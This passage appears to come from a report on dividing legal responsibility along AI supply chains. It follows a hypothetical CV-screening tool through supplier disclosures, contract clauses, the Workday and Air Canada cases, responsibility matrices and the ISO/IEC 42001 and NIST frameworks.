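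An engineer also can't solve this by recording everything and letting the lawyers sort it out because, according to Albiston and colleagues, evidence is useful only if it is relevant and understandable. They distinguish between requirements that software do something and requirements that it not do something. An engineer can show that B's tool displays a notice to applicants by pointing to the notice. Showing that the tool does not reject everyone in a legally protected group is much harder, and sometimes nobody can fully automate the check.

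A tamper-evident record of certain actions can often support such a claim, but somebody has to work out at the design stage which actions to record and why they would count as evidence. At B this might mean storing the model version, the ranking and the reason for each rejection in a form that lets an investigator compare groups later. A lawyer can say what B will need to prove and an engineer can say what the system can record, but if they first talk after a complaint, the data may no longer exist.

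The cache that keeps deleted data is an even simpler case, because the developer may be the only person who knows about it. If that developer does not realise that it raises a legal question, the legal department will not hear about it. Developers who do realise this may still not be taken seriously. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* argues that colleagues tend to believe developers about how a system works, but may discount what they say about its ethical implications. The paper therefore doubts that ethics training, review boards or reporting channels would be enough on their own.

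### Owning a task and answering for the whole system

Much of the disagreement goes away if a company separates responsibility for a task from accountability for the whole system. B's engineer can build and test the log and report anything it fails to record, while legal counsel specifies which events the law requires it to record. The engineer does not have to certify that the tool is lawful, because the head of product is accountable for releasing it.

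The pipe maker was right not to accept responsibility for everything customers might build. The technical lead may also have been right to stay out of customer meetings, provided the programme managers told the engineers what they learned there. The translation engineer is harder to defend. He could have checked his own demos for bias more easily than most people further down the chain, who might each have assumed he had already done it. When an engineer says "not my job", it is useful to ask whether somebody else has both the task and the knowledge to do it.

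Even a limited task requires some authority, because reporting a gap in the log is useful only if the report reaches someone who can postpone the release.

Limited tasks can still add up to an unlawful product. Suppose one engineer at B writes software that extracts work experience from CVs but handles older document formats badly. Another trains the ranking model to favour applicants with a lot of recent experience. Both parts could pass their own tests and still push older applicants down the list when combined. Widder and Nafus found that developers had trouble recognising such combined effects. B therefore needs to assign someone to test the complete tool on realistic applicants, and that person will almost certainly have to be an engineer.

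## How responsibility is divided with suppliers, customers and other partners

B's engineers can test the complete CV-screening tool, but they did not build all of it. The language model comes from A, some of the training CVs may have come from a data vendor, and employers like C decide how much weight recruiters give to the rankings. Each of these companies has information that the others need to comply, and some have commercial reasons to withhold it.

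### What partners have to tell each other

| Information | Who needs it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | B from A, and C from B | C can't tell whether anyone tested the tool on applicants like its own |
| Data origins | B from A and the data vendor | B can't check whether people consented, or which groups are missing |
| Limits of use | B from A, and C from B | C ranks applicants for jobs or in languages that B never tested |
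| Change notices | B from A, and C from B | B relies on tests of a model that A has since replaced |
| Logs | B and C from each other | Nobody can reconstruct why the tool ranked an applicant last |
| Incident reports | B from C, and A from B | B keeps selling a faulty tool to other employers |

Suppose A replaces its model with a cheaper version that summarises long CVs more briefly. B's tool now receives less information about the experience of people with long careers, most of them older, and ranks them lower. B tested the tool thoroughly in the spring, but with the old model. C's recruiters notice fewer older people on their shortlists and assume that fewer applied. If A had announced the update, B could have rerun its tests first. Many model companies let customers keep using a specific version for a while, which would also have given B time, but they eventually retire old versions.

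Most of this information passes downstream, towards the final use, but reports of faults have to go the other way. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, discusses a company that buys an AI system and trains it further on its own data. The buyer's changes may explain some of the system's behaviour, but the buyer can't fully assess the risks without knowing how the developer trained and tested the original. A buyer that finds a fault in the original model needs a way to report it to the developer, who can fix it.

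*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. But a company may also not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. A contract that requires disclosure helps when a company is withholding what it knows, but does much less about a risk that nobody has noticed.

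Instructions to a language model illustrate the interaction problem. A might give its model a standing instruction (a system prompt) to be cautious about unverified claims, and B might add another telling it to prefer well-documented experience. Together, these instructions could lead the model to penalise applicants whose former employers no longer exist. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it added, although the others' prompts can significantly change how the model behaves.

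### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the companies beyond them. Suppose company A supplies a model to B, which supplies C. C may learn that B uses A's model, but it probably doesn't know who labelled A's training data. A may know that B is a customer without ever having heard of C.

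Even companies that know of each other have incomplete information. A knows how it trained the model but not how recruiters will use the rankings, and C has the opposite problem. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". A company that doesn't know who might ask it for an account also can't be sure which records to keep.

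The chain can also change from one use to the next. B's tool might send CVs written in Polish to an outside translation service but process English ones itself. A supplier list that is correct for most applicants would then be incomplete for those with Polish CVs.

Companies can see somewhat further along the supply chain by tracing where data goes. A model supplier could also ask new customers how they plan to use the model, much as banks have to check who their customers are. Cobbe and colleagues think that such checks reach only one or two steps along the chain. Legal rights to information have a similar limit. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that people may ask who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients' identities can answer with general categories of recipient.

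The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how much companies can find out about how their AI is used. "Difficult if not impossible" seems right for A, whose model has thousands of possible uses, but it is too pessimistic for B, which sells one tool for one purpose and can ask its customers how they use it.

The law has changed since 2023, when Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the AI Act. Under that draft, a downstream company could become responsible for training and testing it had no control over, while the original developer had no obligations. The final Act gives the original developer duties of its own. Article 25 also requires a written agreement that helps the downstream company get information from its direct supplier, but does not give it a right to question that supplier's own suppliers.

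Public information can't fill the gap either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 large model developers. The researchers built software to find these documents and used a language model to extract business relationships from them. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so a medium-sized employer would probably not find its own suppliers there.

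### Dividing the work by knowledge and control

If no company can see the whole chain, it makes little sense to hold one of them responsible for everything that happens in it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

Brown sets out a similar approach for British regulators, based on a rapid review of the literature. Brown says regulators should ask what information each company can provide, who has the strongest incentive to deal with a risk, who can do so most effectively, and how far contracts can assign the work.

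How responsibility is divided depends on how the companies share the technology. Brown describes seven arrangements that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies identified. If company A lets company B use its model only by sending queries over the internet, A keeps a lot of control and can block some prohibited uses, but B can't correct the model's errors. If A instead gives B the model to retrain, A knows less about the result, and B needs staff who can monitor it. A company that builds everything itself has the most control and the clearest responsibility.

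Different companies may meet different criteria. When B's tool ranks older applicants too low, A may be best able to fix the model, B to test the ranking, and C to notice the problem first. It is therefore better to divide these tasks among the companies than to make one of them responsible for the bias.

Brown also warns that making information available does not mean anyone will act on it. B could receive A's test results every month and never read them.

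### Who can get a problem fixed

Even when the source of a harm is found, the company that caused it may not want to fix it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company's position in the supply chain affects what it can get from the others. The paper identifies six roles, from infrastructure companies to users, and four responses to a harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing the next one.

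In their main example, which is hypothetical, a company updates software that transcribes what doctors say. The new version is better overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The transcripts go into patients' electronic records, and another company's model uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The estimates get worse, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals stop using the sepsis model. Its maker loses customers because of the transcription update, though it may not know about the update and may never have dealt with the company that made it.

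Hopkins and colleagues then ask what the hospitals could do in three kinds of market.

| Market | Stopping the harm | Getting a repair | Getting compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company controls the whole chain, but has rivals | The hospital may have to replace the entire system | The company can find the fault, but repairs it when that suits its business | The hospital may lack information, but can compare the company with its rivals |
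| One company controls all the AI models | The hospital may have to give up both models because they come as a bundle | The records company may spot the fault, but the model company has little reason to hurry | A court could establish fault, but the hospital has little bargaining power |
| Many small companies compete | The hospital can switch to another sepsis model, which may use the same transcripts | This may be impossible if the companies don't know of each other | The hospital has more bargaining power, if it can find out who was at fault |

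A hospital in a concentrated market may know whom to complain to but be unable to make them act. It has more influence in a competitive market, but may not know whom to complain to, so neither more competition nor better records would solve the problem alone.

The study is based on existing research and information about real companies and products, with no interviews, surveys or fieldwork, so its results for each market are predictions. The general mechanism is real, however. The study cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which grounded millions of travellers and led to a legal dispute with Delta over who should bear the cost. That chain was much easier to trace than the one in the sepsis example, because the computers crashed immediately.

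### How upstream choices limit what B can do

A's choices can still affect the model after B retrains it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Supply Chains* with more than 10,000 image-recognition models. They trained base models to tell land birds from water birds, then trained new models on top of them, as B might do with A's model. Each photograph showed a bird against a land or water background, which stood in for a sensitive characteristic, such as age, that should not affect the answer.

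At both stages, the training minimised a combination of two quantities:

prediction error + α × unfairness

A higher α gives more weight to fairness and less to accuracy during training. The researchers varied α from 0 to 25.6 at each stage and used several definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of positive answers or of false positives for both groups.

Stronger fairness constraints on the base model worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the models built on it. The trade-off also depended more on the base model's definition of fairness than on the one chosen downstream. A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows that the downstream developer can undo the original constraint, but that doing so compromises other goals.

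A could change its training for a good reason and leave B with a tool that is less accurate at the level of fairness B needs. B might then spend weeks adjusting its own training when the limit comes from A's model. The experiment used small models and pictures of birds, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for CVs. But it is decent evidence that B needs to know what A optimised for, as well as how well the finished model performs.

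The paper's other study concerns explanations. Suppose a hiring tool uses one company's software to read CVs and another's to extract work experience. If an applicant asks why the tool rejected them, its maker may have to combine its own explanation with those of its suppliers. Each explanation is an approximation, and the errors accumulate. The researchers prove that the expected squared error at the end of a chain of d models can be as large as

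K^(d−1) × the error of the first model's explanation, plus a further amount from the later models

where K depends on the models and on how imprecise the explanations are. If K is 2, a chain of four models can multiply the first error by eight. If K is below 1, the first error shrinks along the way.

In simulations with artificial data, explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer or included more suppliers at each step. People who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different result. At C, a rejected applicant might spend a year on a qualification that would hardly have affected the ranking.

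### What contracts cover

Companies mostly settle these matters by contract. The table shows the usual arrangement, though large customers can often get better terms.

| Instrument | Who usually drafts it | What it leaves to the customer | Can a small buyer negotiate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information clause | The supplier | Asking for anything outside the standard documents | Rarely with a large model company, sometimes with a smaller vendor |
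| Audit clause | The supplier, or a large customer | Paying for the audit and understanding the results | Rarely, and it may get only an outside auditor's report |
| Change clause | The supplier | Testing each new version in time | Rarely, though it may be able to choose a dated version |
| Indemnity | The supplier | Losses above the limit or outside the listed claims | Rarely |
| EU model clauses | Procurement specialists, for public buyers | Price, liability and most other commercial terms | Yes, if the supplier wants the contract enough |
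| Shared-responsibility table | The cloud or model company | More tasks the more the customer builds itself | No |

An information clause should list the documents the customer will receive and when the supplier must update them. A promise of "reasonable assistance" is too vague if the customer needs results for different age groups before a release. Trade secrets can be a serious obstacle to getting this information. Brown cites an Associated Press investigation of a gunshot-detection system used by American police, whose maker refused to disclose how it worked even in court cases.

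Audit clauses let a customer, or an auditor acting for it, check the supplier's claims. Large technology companies usually prefer to share one auditor's report with all their customers, which is cheaper but may not cover what a particular customer needs to know. Audits can also miss serious problems. Brown gives the example of gold from illegal mines on indigenous land in Brazil, which may have ended up in phones and game consoles despite technology companies' supplier codes of conduct and audits.

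Cobbe and colleagues point out that change clauses often let suppliers alter or withdraw a service at any time. B would want advance notice, access to the new version for testing, and the right to keep using the old one until testing is finished. If B can't get these terms, it can still run a fixed set of test CVs through the model every day and look for sudden changes in the results. B doesn't need A's permission for this, but it has to choose CVs that would reveal a change.

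An indemnity is a promise to cover certain of the other party's losses. Several large AI companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, usually on condition that the customer has used the safety features. Such a promise would not cover a discrimination claim. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company behind it can pay.

Small buyers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Hopkins and colleagues add that these terms can disclaim responsibility and leave customers with the regulatory risk, and that customers have few alternatives because there are few large model developers. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reasonably objects in *AI in your supply chain* that a large number of separately negotiated contracts would be difficult too. If a supplier had 10,000 customers with different notice periods, it could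 hardly update anything. Better standard terms are probably a more realistic goal than individual negotiation.

### The EU's model clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are an attempt at better standard terms, written from the buyer's side. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, building on clauses that the city of Amsterdam developed. There is one set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Both are voluntary, and the Commission has not adopted them as its official position.

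Under the high-risk set, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet many of the AI Act's requirements for providers, including risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight. The buyer can also have the supplier's compliance audited. A public hospital that bought B's tool could attach the clauses to its main contract, but would still have to settle payment, liability and most intellectual property questions there.

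The clauses are most useful in a public tender, where the buyer can make them a condition of bidding. A small council gains a lot because it doesn't need to write its own terms or argue about each one. But if the only suitable supplier refuses to bid, the council has to soften the terms or do without the tool. C, a private company, may copy the clauses too, but a large supplier is less likely to accept them. The 2025 version predates the omnibus, so buyers need to check it against the amended Act.

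These clauses cover B's relationship with its customers, but B's harder negotiation is with A. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and those terms would be more useful to B.

### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies publish tables that show which tasks they do and which they leave to customers. The idea comes from security. Amazon's cloud division, for example, protects its data centres and basic services, and customers must protect what they put there, including by controlling who can log in.

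Microsoft applies the idea to AI by separating the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and how people use the application. If C bought a ready-made assistant, Microsoft would handle most of the platform and application. C would still have to train its staff, set rules for use and control access to its data. If B built its own application on a model that Microsoft hosts, B would also be responsible for the application's design and safety. Amazon has a similar scheme with five levels, from using a public chatbot to training one's own model.

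These tables are useful for finding tasks nobody has taken on, particularly for a small company without a security team. But the supplier writes them, customers can't negotiate them, and they normally describe the service rather than replace the contract. They also mainly cover security and operations. A table might correctly assign the model to A and the application to B, but B would still be the provider of the whole tool under the AI Act.

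### Moving the cost but not the duty

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, not the job applicants or the authority that enforces the AI Act.

Suppose an authority fines B €1 million for an error in its technical documentation that came from A. In their contract, A promised to cover losses from incorrect information, up to €200,000. B has to pay the full fine and can then try to recover €200,000 from A. It may not succeed, because courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone else's fine. B also has to correct the documentation.

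Data protection law puts most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, which only follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI companies tend to call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services and are therefore probably controllers. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract. It has also held that a controller using another company's platform keeps its duties, but is not usually responsible for stages of the processing it doesn't influence.

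B can usually pay someone else to do compliance work but remains liable if they do it badly. The AI Act's rule on rebranding is a partial exception, since it lets the companies agree on who will carry out the provider's obligations. A good contract still helps B comply by giving it a right to the information it needs. Without one, B has to trust third parties blindly, which worried many of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed.

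### Mobley v. Workday

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the vendor of a hiring tool can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Workday sells human resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), from the legal blog Law and the Workplace, explains that he does not claim Workday was his prospective employer.

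The federal laws Mobley relies on apply mainly to employers, employment agencies and their agents. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court was deciding only whether the case could continue. If the agent theory succeeds at trial, a vendor in B's position could not avoid liability simply because the employer makes the final decision.

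In May 2025, the court let Mobley's age claim against Workday go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet a "low bar" at this stage. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law about applicants who were outside the state and sought jobs outside it.

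On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

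Workday's arguments show how a divided supply chain can protect a vendor. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday therefore says that a court could decide whether it acted as an employer's agent only by looking at each job separately. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective.

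Workday may be right about that, but rejected applicants normally have no way to find out. Better logs could settle the question for each applicant, whichever side the answer favoured. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Employers often avoid collecting applicants' ages for good reasons, but this makes age discrimination harder to prove or rule out.

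### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page on the website, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the reduction.

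Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it meant treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

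Air Canada said it would comply with the tribunal's decision. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The reasoning is still persuasive, because the airline chose to put the chatbot in front of customers who had no practical way to check its answers.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal did not have to decide whether an outside supplier shared responsibility. If a supplier had built the chatbot, Moffatt could still have claimed against Air Canada, and the airline would have had to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the money. Recovering C$812 would hardly have justified the legal fees, but the losses could be much larger if a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to thousands of people.

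## Responsibility matrices and management standards

A contract can settle whether company B or employer C keeps the logs of the CV-screening tool, but not which employee does it. Many companies assign work to employees in a responsibility matrix, or RACI matrix, a table that marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The AI Act does not require a matrix, but B could use one as the core of the accountability framework that Article 17 requires.

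### How to build a matrix

1. List the tasks, making each small enough for one person to answer for. Jiang and colleagues suggest covering model design, data stewardship, validation, approval for deployment, operation, independent audit, incident response, redress for users and notifying regulators.
2. List the roles that take part, including any at other companies.
3. For each task, mark who does the work (responsible) and the one role that answers for it and can approve or refuse the result (accountable). One person can be both. Then mark who gives advice beforehand (consulted) and who only hears about the task (informed).
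4. Check every row for empty places, for more than one accountable role, and for accountable people who lack the authority they would need.

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) uses situations instead of tasks as the rows of its responsibility matrix and allocates responsibilities partly by level of risk. B could do something similar by treating small and large updates as separate tasks, so that retraining the ranking model needs a lawyer but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't.

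Missing authority is the hardest problem to spot in a responsibility matrix because the row looks complete. One test is whether the accountable person could delay a release, or pay for a fix, without anyone else's permission.

Suppose B and C first draft a single row for logging, and then repair it.

| Task | B's head of product | B's engineer | B's legal counsel | C's IT manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
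| Draft: logging | Informed | Accountable | Consulted | Accountable |
| Repaired: build and test the log | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Repaired: keep the logs for at least six months | – | Consulted | – | Responsible and accountable |

The draft fails every check. Nobody is responsible for building the log. Two people are accountable, so each can assume the other will deal with it. B's engineer can't postpone a release if the log doesn't work. So the tool could ship without a log even though both companies had agreed on the matrix.

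The corrected matrix has separate rows for building the log and keeping its records because these are separate legal duties. B's head of product, who decides on releases, becomes accountable for building the log, and the engineer does the work. C's IT manager keeps the records that C controls. If B hosts the tool and controls some of the logs, B also needs a row for keeping those.

### The completed matrix for the CV-screening tool

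The matrix below is an invented illustration. No law or standard prescribes this allocation, and companies with different staff would need a different one.

| Task | B: head of product | B: data scientist | B: engineer | B: legal counsel | C: head of recruitment | C: recruiter | C: IT manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk file up to date | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | – | – |
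| Test the rankings for age bias | Accountable | Responsible | – | Consulted | Informed | – | – |
| Build and test the log | Accountable | Consulted | Responsible | Consulted | – | – | Informed |
| Approve and release a model update | Accountable | Responsible | Responsible | Consulted | Informed | Informed | Informed |
| Report a serious incident to the authority | Consulted | Consulted | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | – | Consulted |
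| Keep the logs for at least six months | – | – | Consulted | – | – | – | Responsible and accountable |
| Oversee the rankings in daily use | Informed | Consulted | – | – | Accountable | Responsible | – |
| Suspend the tool and report a suspected problem | Informed | – | – | Informed | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted |

B's legal counsel is accountable for the incident report because the head of product would have a commercial reason to delay it. The head of product is already accountable for half the tasks and, with that many approvals to give, may start signing without reading. A larger company could divide the approvals among more people.

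Nobody at company B can give orders to company C's recruiters, so the person accountable for each task works at the company with the legal duty. Where the matrix requires one company to consult or inform the other's staff, this will only work reliably if the contract requires it too.

Compared with Jiang and colleagues' list, the matrix still lacks rows for redress and independent audit. Without a row for redress, nobody would be assigned to answer a rejected applicant who complained. Checking the existing rows would not reveal these omissions, because the rows cover only the tasks that somebody thought to list.

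### Tools sorted by role and stage

Assigning someone a task doesn't help much if they have no good way to do it. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, fairness-testing software and templates for documenting data, and sorts them by whose work they address and at what stage of an AI system's life.

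Only 82 of the tools (36%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even counting hypothetical case studies. Of these 82, 78% addressed the work of developers and 54% that of designers, but only 18% addressed organisational leaders, 11% end users and 10% the communities that a system affects. (A tool could count for several groups.) Data collection, data processing and model building were each covered by at least half of the 82, but only 27% covered monitoring, 23% deployment and 17% the initial decision about whether the system was worth building.

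B's data scientist would therefore have plenty of tools to choose from, while the managers who approve releases and the recruiters at C would have few. The actual gap may be smaller, however, because the researchers sorted tools by the stage they address, not the stage at which people use them. A model card that C reads after buying the tool, for example, counts under model building. Managers may also need fewer tools than developers, since a budget and the power to stop a release are probably more useful to them than another checklist.

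The review arranges the tools in a matrix, with six groups of stakeholders as rows and nine stages as columns. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend it as a blueprint for assigning responsibilities. An organisation could go through the 54 cells and decide what each group has to do at each stage, and with which tools. During monitoring, for example, C's recruiters might have to report odd rankings, using a form that B provides. But the researchers found no validated tool that involved end users in deciding whether a system was worth building, and only one that involved affected communities.

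This is a good checklist for finding people and stages that a company has forgotten, but the rows are too broad for assigning compliance work. "Designers" includes both product managers and compliance experts, so if B copied these headings, a product manager would share a row with the person who checks that manager's compliance. "Deployers" means people who test, audit or integrate a system, which is not how the AI Act uses the term.

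Some of the same researchers later used a responsibility matrix in a method for outside assessors, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). The assessor identifies the individuals in each role, then uses the matrix to decide which stages to ask each of them about. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. At the agency, three of the seven people they interviewed were each a designer, developer and deployer. A matrix with separate columns for those roles would have looked like a proper division of labour, even though the same people built and validated the system.

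### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A matrix usually covers one product or project. Management standards cover how the whole organisation assigns and updates responsibilities. Two of the main ones for AI are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Roles inside the organisation | Top management assigns responsibilities and authority and makes them known, and staff have a way to report concerns | The organisation documents roles and lines of communication, and executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
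| Suppliers | The organisation divides responsibilities with suppliers and partners, and makes sure that what it buys fits its own approach to AI | Policies cover the risks of outside software and data, with plans for serious failures |
| Customers | The organisation divides responsibilities with customers and considers their needs | The organisation collects feedback from outside the development team and tells affected people about incidents |
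| Outside check | Accredited bodies can certify the organisation | No certificate, and use is voluntary |

The ISO standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). It also has its own roles for organisations, including provider, producer, customer and partner, which don't quite match the AI Act's. C, for example, would be a customer under the standard and a deployer under the Act. A company that uses both needs to work out its role under each.

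Neither document requires a RACI matrix or limits each task to one accountable person, so companies can keep whatever format they already use. But B could document its logging roles as badly as the defective row does, and an auditor who checked only that the roles existed might accept it.

### What a certificate proves

If B obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its salespeople will probably show it to C. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) points out that the certificate covers how the company handles AI risks and does not prove that a given product is safe, legal or fair.

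Suppose B's process requires a bias test before each release. The auditor checks records from a few products and sees that people did the tests and signed them. But B chose the pass mark, and its CV-screening tool passed even though it ranked many older applicants too low. B followed its own process, but the tool might still break the law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law, so the certificate can't show whether the pass mark was strict enough. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) finds the same limit for security, because the standard doesn't set technical security levels for a system's parts.

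The certificate also has less legal weight in the EU than customers might expect. Darapaneni and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the harmonised standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that the standard does not directly address the Act's specific requirements. Even the new European standard on quality management would help B show only that it complies with Article 17, not that the tool's log works.

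Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a company that sells medical AI. They expect its management-standard certificate to shorten the work on Article 17 and satisfy a distributor that wants proof of good governance. In a negligence case, the certificate would be evidence that the company took care, but it would not replace the assessment of the medical product itself. According to *LAAF* (2026), there is little evidence about how companies have adopted the standard because accredited certification only began in 2024–2025.

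### Tasks for software agents

Some recent matrices have a column for software. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents help a bank's staff manage automated loan decisions. Its matrix makes the software responsible for individual decisions and the business manager accountable for them. The software is both responsible and accountable for creating work tickets.

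If a customer complains about a loan decision and the software never passes the complaint on, the bank can repair the software or switch it off, but somebody still has to answer to the customer and, if necessary, pay compensation. Cranefield and Oren argue that software agents could usefully take part in accountability by keeping records, explaining their failures and accepting corrected plans. This might well make the agents more reliable, but it would not give the customer anyone to claim against.

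*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers a better rule. Agents may do the work, but a "Responsibility Anchor" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The anchor is a person or formal organisational role with the authority to accept or reject that risk. A product owner counts as an anchor only if the job really includes this authority, which B's engineer lacked in the defective logging row.

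Other matrices mostly follow this rule. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing AI agents, makes an executive accountable for defining levels of risk and gives the platform's own agent only a consulting role. The agent is responsible for some dashboards, but a human role is accountable for them.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) makes a software agent both responsible and accountable for detecting deadlocks, in which agents block one another. Yet one person supervises this agent and another audits it, so marking the supervisor as accountable would be more accurate.

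Goujon also makes two people accountable for putting a new policy for the agents into production. This breaks the usual rule of one accountable person, but it is justified because both have to sign, so neither can assume that the other has dealt with it. A third person writes the policy and is not allowed to approve it. Goujon requires three separate people however small the organisation is, which could be difficult for a startup but would have prevented the overlap at the housing agency.

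B could use an AI agent to run the age-bias test whenever the model changes. The data scientist would then choose the test CVs and check the agent's work, and the head of product would remain accountable. B would also need to add a row to the matrix for maintaining the agent and noticing if it stops running. C could not hand the oversight of rankings to an agent, because the AI Act requires natural persons to do it.

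The bank example also shows how a badly filled cell can let a problem through. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta tested their system in a sandbox with scripted scenarios. In the script, a data scientist discovers that applicants' ZIP codes help to reduce credit losses and adds them to the model. ZIP codes correlate with income and can introduce a hidden bias, but nobody at the bank objects until a customer complains. This is unsurprising, because under the matrix the ethics manager has no part in optimising the model and is only informed when the business manager approves it. If the bank had to consult the ethics manager before approval, it might catch the problem before any customer applied.

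### Whether matrices change what people do

A responsibility matrix should help most when work goes undone because everyone thinks it belongs to someone else. But the works that propose these matrices contain little evidence that using one changes behaviour. Goujon's book is conceptual and contains no measurements. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta report that their system met all its objectives, but they wrote the test scenarios themselves, and no real bank employee had to change how they worked. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that researchers explore how useful responsibility matrices are for AI.

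Kim and colleagues come closest to a practical test. They tried their method on the two real systems, interviewed six experts, and report early evidence that the method is usable and can find problems. However, members of the research team carried out the assessments, and the matrix was only one of the method's four parts, so its own contribution is unclear. The researchers say that testing effectiveness properly would need a randomised study over time. A company with many product teams could run a rough version fairly cheaply by giving half of them a matrix and, a year later, counting the compliance tasks left undone in each half.

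Such a study should also look for side effects. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who observed that people become more cautious about change when they expect to answer for their decisions. At B, this caution could delay a harmful model update, but also a fix for the age bias.

A matrix can easily become performative compliance too. B might draw up a table for the auditor and never show it to the engineers. A simple way to check is to ask the people listed as responsible and accountable what their tasks are, without letting them look at the table. Kim and colleagues' assessors could notice this because they interview named individuals as well as collecting documents.

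Even a matrix that people use will go out of date. If B's data scientist leaves, the row with her name in it still looks full but has no owner. Job titles need less updating than names, but people may not notice when a post is vacant. Goujon gives every human role a holder and a deputy, which covers holidays and resignations but not a reorganisation that abolishes the role.

Changes to the system cause similar problems. If B starts sending Polish CVs to an outside translation service, someone has to manage that supplier, and no row covers it. If C retrains the tool in a way that makes C the provider, the matrix changes much more, because C then needs its own rows for most of what B did before. A matrix is also another document to keep current, which most of the professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed already struggled to do with their compliance documents.

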